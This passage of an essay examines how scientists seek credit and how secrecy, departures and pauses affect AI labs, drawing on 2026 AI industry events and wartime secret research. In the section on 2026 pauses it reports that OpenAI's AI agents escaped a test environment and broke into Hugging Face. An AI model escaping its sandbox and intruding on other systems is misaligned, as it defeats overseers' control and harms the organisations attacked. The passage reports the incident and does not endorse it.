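Anthropic's claim was narrower than some of the headlines. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the company acknowledged earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and claimed only that Claude seemed to be the first to recognize key features of the wider system. Nobody yet knew what the system did, and other scientists had not reviewed the results.

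Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he found the enzymes in 2022 and his group identified the accompanying RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had also used the 2022 experimental data that Anthropic said Claude had found for itself. They called the systems "jumbotrons" but had not published them in a journal or as a preprint.

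Mestre had, however, shown them to Claude, which he had used for three years and had given drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts on the enzymes. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) brought his doubts to a wide audience. He told CNN he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports two explanations he offered. Anthropic might have trained the model on information related to his research, or its scientists might have supplied more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He thought the second more plausible. Anthropic said that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

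A third explanation is that both groups found the same thing independently. Merton would have expected this, since the data and search tools were available to anyone with the skill to use them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a Stanford team had also described a comparable but distinct system. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

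Anthropic has priority under the usual rule because it disclosed the system first. Mestre could have protected himself by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, when he finished each draft. Anyone could later have checked that the draft existed on that date, though not whether Claude had used it. Employees of a secretive lab could use the same method to establish deferred credit.

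The dispute was also about how much credit Claude deserved. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists, and that its lead author had worked with Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. A university would have advertised these people, but Anthropic put Claude in the headline. It had a commercial reason to, since Claude is its product. An AI company may often gain more by crediting its model than by crediting its staff.

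A later result raised the same problem. In November 2026, Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* reported that Anthropic's researchers had used Claude to find vaults in bacteria and viruses. Vaults are hollow protein structures known from animal cells. Leonard Rome, who discovered them in 1986 and had recently become an adviser to the project, called the finding very exciting but found it hard to say how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's enormous resources.

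Some scientists have already become more guarded. Mestre said he was moving his work to open-source models, and elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* reports that some other biologists keep unpublished results away from commercial AI or plan to. A few weeks earlier, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, some people suspected it of building on the ideas of two Spanish mathematicians. Leading mathematicians then signed a statement warning that their colleagues would stop sharing results if such suspicions spread.

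A joint project could have this trouble among its own staff. If every team used the same AI system, and the system learned from their work, it might pass one team's idea to another without anyone noticing. The first team would feel robbed, and the second would believe the idea was its own. Researchers who feared this might hide their best ideas from the system, which would slow both their work and the project.

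### What automation does to personal credit

The same confusion about credit could arise in AI research itself. Business Today reported in September on Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate should be treated as rough because Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, used its own models to make the ratings.

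Automation might weaken the wish for credit by leaving researchers less to claim. A researcher who types a broad instruction and reads a report the next morning will struggle to present the result as a personal achievement. Colleagues may attribute her success to having more computers. Much of the recognition would then go to the model, or to the manager who assigned the machines. The most impressive results might also stay secret. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

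The opposite argument is that people will hurry while their contribution still counts. A merger might increase this pressure by giving the machines more computing power.

Hill and Stein's model helps show when each argument applies. Suppose first that half the credit for any result goes to AI, no matter when the scientist finishes. Like a ten-year embargo, this makes her put less effort into starting projects, but if she has no rival, she still works on each one for 2.40 years. Now suppose her share of the credit keeps falling at a rate of 0.3 a year, halving about every 28 months. This rate adds to her discount rate, just as the risk from a rival would. She stops after about 1.25 years, and the quality of her work falls from 0.909 to 0.714, even though no other person is competing with her.

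Researchers may both start fewer projects of their own and rush the ones they start, especially if they believe that Anthropic's percentage will keep climbing as it did between February and August. The enzyme search gives mixed evidence on whether AI will take longer to replace people at having good ideas than at carrying them out. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London called it a real shift that Claude had to judge for itself what was interesting in the data, but Finkelstein thinks AI is much better at finding a needle in a haystack than at imaginative breakthroughs.

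None of this is direct evidence that AI researchers are hurrying for the sake of their reputations. Faster work would not prove it either, because AI tools also speed up people who do not care about credit. Better evidence would be researchers using these tools only to finish sooner, when they could have spent the time saved checking their results more thoroughly.

As AI takes over more of the work, the pace of a joint project would also depend less on how hard its scientists wanted to push and more on what its directors allowed the machines to do. The wish for credit could still influence those directors. A director who approved the last great experiment before machines took over might expect to be remembered for it, and would have the power to approve it early.

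## Departures, new companies and calls to slow down

Researchers who think their employer is moving too slowly, too fast or in the wrong direction can argue from inside or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit. A resignation is better evidence of what somebody wants than a survey answer, because people who resign usually give something up. But they seldom state all their reasons, and observers tend to guess the rest.

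### The chatbot that Google held back

Noam Shazeer, a co-author of Google's 2017 transformer paper, left the company in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot called Meena. His colleague Daniel De Freitas had started Meena as a side project, under a program that let employees spend a fifth of their time on their own ideas. Shazeer recalled that De Freitas got few staff and so recruited "an army of 20% helpers who were ignoring their day jobs" (Business Insider, 2023).

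Shazeer said he left because of Google's caution. He told the venture capital firm a16z, one of his investors, that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun", so he and De Freitas decided to start a company and "maximally accelerate". An investor would have liked to hear that, but the explanation fits what Google had done.

Shazeer probably left because Google refused to let the public use the chatbot, rather than for lack of scientific credit. Google had demonstrated Meena publicly in 2020, and other papers had cited the transformer paper more than 125,000 times by 2024, according to Fortune (2024). A joint project that let its staff publish but did not release its systems could lose someone like Shazeer for the same reason.

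Their startup, Character.AI, raised about $150 million. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license its technology and bring the founders back. *The Batch*'s *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that 30 of the roughly 130 employees went with them, and that Character.AI stopped developing its own models and switched to open ones such as Meta's Llama. Shazeer told Fast Company that Google had the most brilliant researchers in the world and that bringing the technology back was "the right thing to do". The deal also reportedly earned him between $750 million and $1 billion (NDTV, *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*, 2026). Access to Google's computers is another likely reason, though he did not mention it to Fast Company.

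In June 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google again, this time for OpenAI. His announcement, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026), praised both companies and gave no reason for the move. The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* infers that a nine-figure sum may not be enough to keep a researcher from joining a company that people regard as the frontier. Chang's *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (2026) reports that he will work on model-building methods. With that much money, he probably did not move mainly for pay, but he could have been curious, ambitious or tired of his old job.

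### Founders who wanted more caution

Other researchers left because they wanted their employer to take more care. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues around the end of 2020, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. He has said they had their own idea of how to develop AI safely and thought carrying it out would be more productive than continuing to argue with OpenAI's leaders. Amodei denies that they objected to OpenAI's commercial deal with Microsoft, though outsiders often infer this.

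Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) the next month. He said he wanted to build a safe superintelligent system without the distraction of products. People usually infer that he could not stay at OpenAI after helping to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, a decision reversed within days. Sutskever said SSI might release nothing until it had made a fundamental advance in safety, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). But SSI also promised in its founding statement to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

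Less famous people also left OpenAI that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of AI had gone, and that people focused on those risks were "being increasingly marginalized". Jan Leike, who had led a safety team, complained publicly that it had struggled to get computing power, and moved to Anthropic. Cautious researchers also want large computers, because they need powerful models to study.

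These disputes over safety added to the competition. Anthropic became one of OpenAI's main rivals, and SSI raised $1 billion to build a third kind of lab. If a joint project had a monopoly on large training runs, people who disagreed with it about safety could not leave to start a competing frontier company, and its directors would have less reason to listen to them.

### Why Thinking Machines lost its founders

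Mira Murati resigned as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024, saying she wanted time for her own exploration. Her startup, Thinking Machines Lab, raised about $2 billion in July 2025, the largest first funding round in Silicon Valley's history. Four of its co-founders have since left.

Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI, along with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. Murati reportedly told staff that she had fired Zoph for unethical conduct. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, wrote that Zoph had told Murati he was thinking of leaving and that she had fired him two days later. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct.

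Kahn and Goldman suggest several reasons for the losses:

- Established companies could offer much more cash, and shares that employees could expect to sell sooner.
- Thinking Machines may have struggled to get enough AI chips.
- Some staff had been frustrated by the lack of a clear product plan. The three men who returned to OpenAI in January joined Simo's side of the company, which makes products, instead of its research division.

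Much of this comes from one unnamed former OpenAI researcher who is in touch with people at the startup. The researcher thought the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", said the frustration over products had since eased, and suspected Simo of trying to spoil Murati's next fundraising round.

Thinking Machines had published papers and articles about training methods, which frontier companies now tend to keep secret. These founders still went back to a company that discloses less, so they apparently valued something else more than the chance to publish. They were already well known, and a younger researcher might have weighed the choice differently.

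Lilian Weng, the fourth co-founder, left in the summer of 2026. She said that the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Within days, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. The job is consistent with her explanation, but it also put her close to what may be the most important research in the field.

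### The market for researchers in summer 2026

Weng's move prompted Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, which gathered the reasons researchers gave for changing companies. They wanted computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to follow their preferred technical approach. Some wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public. Axios judged that status, ambition and ideological differences could matter as much as money in a field where people think their work may decide who develops transformative AI first. A recruiter attributed the moves partly to money and partly to "some ego about changing the world".

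That remark comes closer to describing a desire for priority than anything the researchers told Jasmine Sun. But it is a recruiter's opinion of other people, and wanting to change the world is not quite the same as wanting credit for it. The desire for computing power is just as ambiguous, because curious researchers need chips as much as ambitious ones do.

John Jumper also left Google for Anthropic that June. He had already won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so he almost certainly did not lack recognition. Meta spent heavily to recruit leading researchers for its superintelligence team and then lost several of them, some to OpenAI.

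Some researchers feared that AI would soon automate their work and end their bargaining power. This gave them a financial reason to move quickly, much like the scientist in the earlier example whose share of the credit shrank each year.

A source told Axios that Amodei had expressed concern about recruits who join Anthropic for the money. In The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries*, the engineer Gergely Orosz points out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI lab, which makes the complaint strange.

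The company tries to test for commitment. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* describes a culture interview in which one applicant was asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Another wrote on an anonymous workplace forum that they had admitted they would be unhappy, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. This is a good question for a lab that may need to pause, but the answers are less useful because candidates can guess what the interviewer wants to hear, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching.

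People who work for money might be quite easy to manage in a joint project if they received a fixed salary, because they would lose no money during a pause. At a company that pays them partly in shares, a pause could cost them a great deal of money.

None of this measures how many researchers leave. Reporters cover a Nobel laureate who changes jobs, but not the hundreds of colleagues who stay. Calculating a retention rate would require a list of everyone in a research post on a given date and a count of those still there a year later. Kokotajlo's "nearly half" was one former insider's estimate for a small group, and the 30 people who left Character.AI, about 23 percent of its staff, moved as part of a deal between companies. These figures don't show whether a sense of mission keeps researchers longer than pay does.

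### A call for a way to slow down

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of rival AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on technical and political tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

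The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later, with a third party to support it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who endorsed the statement, argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signers want progress at least as fast as their opponents do, and object only to an extreme acceleration.

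The signers also disagreed with each other. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes some of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new tools would not become sprawling or excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, by contrast, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

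Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes one of the signers, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find "big training wins" and now rather wished it were harder. At least one researcher has therefore begun to worry about making the discoveries his job rewards.

### Who signed

No one has published the share of research staff who signed, but Andrew Trask compared the number of signers with the number of employees on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures:

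| Employer | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These percentages are shares of all employees, including salespeople, recruiters and lawyers, so they could understate support among researchers. If a quarter of each company's employees did research and every signer was a researcher, 39 percent of researchers at Anthropic and 13 percent at OpenAI would have signed. However, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the public list made on the day it appeared, includes a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic. Many other signers gave no job title, or only "member of technical staff", so nobody can work out the true share from the list.

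The list is also weak evidence of what employees who didn't sign think. Some may not have heard about the statement in time, and others may have disagreed with it or wanted to stay out of politics. The list had grown to 1,324 signers by early August, according to Willison.

Support was much broader among senior scientists. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines signed, as did Anthropic's chief science officer and Amodei. They stand to gain a lot of credit from the next advance, but their reputations are already secure, so a pause would hurt them less than it would a newcomer who has yet to make a name.

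Signing took little courage at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, so some of them apparently saw a risk. An earlier public letter, in 2024, had only 13 signers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, according to The Hill. Those signers were asking for the freedom to criticize their employers, which is harder to request than something the employers also want.

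### When a shared pause would hold

Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma: everyone might be safer if all the companies slowed down, but each fears losing if it slows down alone. Whether that description is right depends partly on how much the companies and their researchers want to be first.

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to pause. The numbers below are illustrative, and show how good each outcome is for your lab:

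| | The other lab pauses | The other lab continues |
|---|---|---|
| Your lab pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Your lab continues | 2 | 1 |

Here your lab should pause if it expects the other to pause, since 3 is better than 2, and continue if it expects the other to continue. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If both labs could reliably check on each other, neither would have a reason to cheat.

A lab might also gain a reward, b, for making a breakthrough while the other lab is paused. The reward could be revenue or credit for the discovery. Continuing alone would be worth 2 + b. If b is greater than 1, each lab does better by continuing no matter what the other does, and the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections alone would then fail, and someone would need the power to stop or punish a lab that continued.

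Some of the signers' comments fit the assurance game. John Schulman of Thinking Machines valued the statement for creating "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, and wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms for it voluntarily. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI seemed closer to the other view. He wrote that competitive pressure rewards whoever is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk, and he called for verifiable international coordination.

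A joint project could stop researchers from continuing alone during a pause, because its directors would control the computers. Researchers who wanted credit could no longer gain it by ignoring a pause, but they could still lobby against one. The statement is some evidence that many researchers, especially senior ones, would accept a pause that applied to everybody. It is weaker evidence of how they would behave if a pause delayed their own results, because signing it did not delay their work.

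### Work during the pauses of 2026

Some of them soon experienced a real pause in training. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and in August the company announced that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks.

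OpenAI's pause covered only part of the company's work, so researchers could comply and still pursue other results. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025.

But the record is not good evidence of greater ambition. By mid-August, OpenAI's AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human workday, so a researcher could run more experiments without trying harder.

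OpenAI could also enforce a restriction without relying on its staff's goodwill. After the break-in, it deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and cut off researchers' access to it, according to Nolan. An outsider cannot easily tell whether staff obey a pause because they agree with it or because they have no alternative.

Resignations would be hard to interpret too. Two weeks is too short for most people to find another job, and a researcher who expected work to resume would have little reason to look for one. One signer, Jacob Coxon, quit Anthropic in September 2026, but he left with a warning that AI could kill everyone, not in protest that the company had slowed down. A year-long pause would better test how long ambitious researchers are willing to wait.

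### Leaving requires somewhere to go

OpenAI's staff made their most effective threat to leave in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. About 700 of some 770 employees signed a letter saying that they might resign and join Microsoft unless the board stepped down. Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them and had the money and computers to continue their work. Altman returned within days. The episode shows how much power researchers have when another employer is ready to hire them all. It does not show that they wanted to go faster, because they may have acted out of loyalty or to protect the value of their shares.

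The same threat to resign would be weaker in a joint project with a monopoly on large training runs. Losing hundreds of people would still hurt the directors, but those people could not resume frontier work anywhere in the member countries. Even when rivals were free to compete, Character.AI stopped building its own models after raising $150 million, and Thinking Machines struggled to keep its founders despite having $2 billion. A group that left a joint project would need at least that much money and a country outside the agreement that could supply the chips. Small experiments and theoretical work would need much less, so a few researchers could keep developing new methods elsewhere, though noncompetes and secrecy law might restrict them further.

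People who could not leave might try harder to get their way from inside. De Freitas found enough colleagues to build Meena even though Google gave him few staff. The directors of a joint project could refuse such a group the computers for a large training run, but they would find it harder to stop the group from preparing for such a run with small experiments and then arguing that the project should not waste the work.

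## How secret government programs gave scientists credit

Researchers who stay in a secret monopoly may still want recognition for what they discover. Governments have run secret research on a large scale since the Second World War, and they have usually offered scientists a substitute for publication. Many programs gave internal credit through secret journals, medals and promotion. A few gave deferred credit by holding dated papers and letting journals print them later. Physicists devised a deferred scheme in 1939, before any government had asked them to keep their work secret.

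### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more neutrons, those could split further nuclei, and the chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep such results from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered the suggestion with "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on letters and interviews.

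Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, saying that he might cable later to propose withholding results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. Joliot's group now knew they had a competitor and had no reason to think he would wait to publish. When no cable came, they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

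The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. In March, days after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay the Columbia papers. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual and share manuscripts with cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark, but the journals would not print the papers until it was safe. The journals' records would show who was first, and many of the peers whose opinion counted would hear of a discovery at once.

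Leading British physicists agreed to help, but Joliot refused. He and his colleagues later recalled that he disliked secrecy on principle, that the group thought a bomb was many years away, and that they doubted everyone would keep to the agreement. If others published first, the French might lose both the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. An American press release had already wrongly described their March result as confirming work done in Washington.

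The plan would have protected Joliot only against rivals who kept the agreement. In the earlier game between two labs, pausing is a lab's best choice only if it expects the other to pause. Joliot had heard about the plan from two refugees loosely connected to Columbia, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi might have made it more believable. In April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments in response, and Columbia gave up on the plan and published too.

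In 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. He also suggested paying extra to physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves, since they gave up the most by not publishing. The government committee he approached did not act on the idea. Economists call such extra pay a compensating differential, and Stern measured one of this kind among biologists almost sixty years later.

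In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on neptunium, an element that forms when uranium absorbs neutrons. Physicists as far away as Britain protested because they saw that this was a step toward a bomb, which McMillan and Abelson had not noticed. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before publication. The committee would clear harmless papers and circulate sensitive ones to a limited number of people. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks he had stopped the publication of all sensitive American work on fission.

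*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses Szilard's campaign in discussing whether to classify AI research, and quotes a remark that physicists, not generals, started scientific secrecy. The government took no part in Breit's scheme.

Breit offered much the same credit as Weisskopf's cable, so the offer cannot explain why he succeeded where Szilard had failed. The war had changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. French and British physicists had also stopped publishing on fission when the war began, so Americans who kept quiet had fewer rivals to fear. And nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, whereas AI researchers can post a paper online without asking anyone.

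Some scientists who agreed to secrecy disliked it. When Szilard asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor, Fermi lost his temper. He kept the result secret only after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked him to. German scientists got the measurement wrong and gave up on carbon, which left them dependent on a rare form of hydrogen they could never get enough of.

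### The plutonium papers

The discovery of plutonium shows how deferred credit worked. Glenn Seaborg told the Academy of Achievement that his group at Berkeley first bombarded uranium with deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen, on December 14, 1940. They soon suspected that they had made element 94. They reported that suspicion in a letter, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946), which reached the *Physical Review* on January 28, 1941. The group obtained chemical proof on the night of February 23 and sent the journal another letter in March. They voluntarily withheld both letters from publication.

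*How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024), by the physics editor Robert Garisto, describes a folder of correspondence about the papers' release. In March 1946 John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review*, had 18 withheld letters and articles ready to print. He offered Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, the chance to stop them. Condon wanted them published but worried about "spy scare hysteria" and suggested checking first. Richard Tolman, who had led the Manhattan Project's declassification committee, replied that such a paper belonged to its author and that nobody was legally obliged to ask permission, though asking would be prudent. The plutonium letters appeared in the April issue, and the January letter carried a printed note giving the date it was received. Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951.

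The wait was a little over five years. At the discount rate of 0.1 a year used in the earlier example, credit delayed that long is worth about 59 percent as much as immediate credit. The loss is considerable, but smaller than under a ten-year embargo.

The arrangement had several advantages that a joint AI project might lack. A journal held the dated papers, so the authors did not have to rely on their employer's records. The war had a recognizable end. The government described plutonium in a public report days after the atomic bombings, which left little reason to keep the papers secret. No outsider published the discovery before the papers came out.

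A longer embargo would have made that last advantage less secure, because people inside a secret program can lose credit to outsiders who work out the science themselves, even if nobody leaks anything. In the fall of 1945, nine young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania began working out the physics of the bomb, starting from the government's report and going beyond it. By early 1946 they had compiled a book for publication, according to Physics Today (2012).

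A date of receipt also doesn't divide credit within a team. Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl signed both plutonium letters, and Wahl, then a graduate student, was working on the chemistry on the night of the proof. Neither shared the Nobel Prize. Secrecy may not have been the reason, since the prize covered Seaborg and McMillan's wider work on elements heavier than uranium. But junior researchers in a joint project would need a record of who did what as well as when.

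Seaborg himself later accused the Department of Energy of removing harmless material from his personal diary, in a 1994 article described in APS's *Secrecy and Physics*. A scientist who accepts deferred credit has to trust both the people who promise it and the officials who will control the papers decades later.

### Secret journals and nuclear tests

After the war, the American national laboratories made secrecy permanent for much of their work. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes a "classified community" with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. Westwick argues that scientists accepted it for both practical and patriotic reasons. A physicist with a security clearance could present a result, hear criticism and build a reputation, though only among others with clearances. Codebreakers gained a similar outlet in 1956, when the National Security Agency, which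 makes and breaks codes for the American government, started a classified technical journal.

Official prizes also went to people whose best work was secret. The Atomic Energy Commission gave its Lawrence Award to weapons designers as well as to scientists who published. Outsiders could learn who had won but could not examine the designers' prizewinning work.

At the Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two American centers for designing nuclear weapons, a successful test was the most important mark of standing. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson moved there in 1987 to study the scientists. He writes in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that the laboratory's main product was tests, since other sites manufactured the weapons. Tests settled technical questions, trained newcomers and established who ranked above whom. In *Nuclear Rites*, Gusterson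 treats them as rituals of initiation. He told Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, that designers lived for testing their designs.

A nuclear test was unusually good evidence of a designer's skill. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) calls testing the definitive feedback on designers' work and notes that some new designs did not perform as expected. The United States carried out 1,032 tests between 1945 and 1992. Colleagues could see whether a design had worked, so a designer could earn their respect without publishing.

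Scientists earn this kind of internal credit by doing work that a government may later want to stop. When the United States suspended nuclear testing in 1992, weapons designers lost what Gusterson, in an interview with Guernica, calls "a forbidden experiment", and some felt bitter. Large training runs might play the same part in a joint AI project. If researchers earned their standing by running them, a pause would not only delay their work but also take away their way of earning that standing.

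Livermore did adapt. At a meeting in 1993, one laboratory director said that the labs could keep existing weapons reliable without tests if they got the same resources as before. The government agreed to a program that initially cost $4.5 billion a year and gave the scientists giant lasers and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Gusterson found that the laboratory developed new ways to train people and rank their judgment. Within a decade, its leaders went from insisting that tests were essential to saying they were not. The directors of a joint project could try something similar during a pause by giving computing time and senior posts to people who study existing models, though the nuclear precedent suggests this would be expensive.

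Gusterson's account relies on interviews because secrecy kept him from watching the scientists at work, as Danny Reviews' *Nuclear Rites* points out. People who had spent years designing weapons may have described their motives to him in the best light.

### Soviet honors without names

The Soviet Union went further in separating honors from publicity. Sergei Korolev led the design of the rockets that launched Sputnik in 1957 and carried Yuri Gagarin into space in 1961. He was twice made a Hero of Socialist Labor, received a Lenin Prize and was elected a full member of the Academy of Sciences. But Soviet newspapers called him only the "Chief Designer", and he wrote for *Pravda* under a pseudonym. Foreigners sometimes credited Sputnik to Leonid Sedov, a scientist who spoke for the program at conferences abroad. *Pravda* revealed Korolev's role after his death in January 1966, and the state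 buried his ashes in the Kremlin Wall.

Korolev was extremely productive under this arrangement, but his case is weak evidence of whether a scientist would choose it. The Soviet police had arrested him in 1938, and he spent part of his imprisonment designing aircraft and rockets for the state. He could not have moved to an American company to get public recognition.

Hiding Soviet designers' names from the public did not stop them from competing either. Korolev quarreled with Valentin Glushko, the leading designer of rocket engines, over which fuels to use in a Moon rocket, and ended up taking engines from a designer who had worked mostly on aircraft. Another rival, Vladimir Chelomei, won approval for his own plan to send cosmonauts around the Moon. All of them worked for the same state, so their quarrels show that a single government program can contain serious rivalry. It is unclear from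 the quarrels how much each man cared about recognition, because money, influence and technical conviction were also at stake.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

The clearest case of outsiders repeating a secret discovery comes from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was unnecessary in principle, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson then found practical methods. Academics in the United States later reached the same ideas independently and published them.

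| Result | At GCHQ, in secret | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Secure messages are possible without a shared secret key | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| A method based on multiplying large prime numbers | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 |
| A way for two people to create a shared key in the open | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

GCHQ named its three discoverers in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then the public methods were named after the academics who had published them, and companies had built products on those methods. All five academics went on to win the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Historians now accept, based on GCHQ's dated internal papers, that it was first, but the academics have kept most of the credit.

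Outsiders published an equivalent of Cocks's method before the secrecy ended, which did not happen with plutonium. Suppose outsiders take four years on average to reach a secret result, roughly the gap between Cocks's method and the public version, and are equally likely to reach it in any month. The chance that nobody has published it is then about 29 percent after five years and about one in 400 after 24 years, the time Cocks waited. We cannot estimate the real rate from one case, but long embargoes clearly serve scientists poorly in a field where others are working on the same problems. A joint AI project that had ended outside competition could more credibly promise delayed credit.

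Ellis wrote an internal history of the discovery in 1987. He accepted that cryptography's value depends on what adversaries do not know, and thought that cryptographers needed closed communities large enough to keep their work good. He seems to have made peace with getting credit only inside the agency. But GCHQ made little practical use of the idea, while people outside turned it into a basic part of internet commerce. A secret agency may be able to keep a discoverer fairly content and still waste much of the discovery.

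### How secrecy orders affected inventors

Single cases can't show how often that happens, but Gross (2022) studied a much larger group in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. From July 1940 the American patent office could suspend a patent application and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. Disclosing it could eventually bring two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, for inventions ranging from radar to synthetic rubber, and lifted nearly all those still in force on November 30, 1945.

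Later patents cited the inventions that officials had made secret more than 1.5 times as often as they cited typical patents from the same field and year, so a simple comparison would confuse the effects of secrecy with those of the inventions' importance. Gross instead compared companies and other patent holders by the share of their wartime applications in a field that had become secret. He checked whether each one still patented in that field from 1946 to 1960, compared with its own record in the 1930s. He included only those that had patented before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order.

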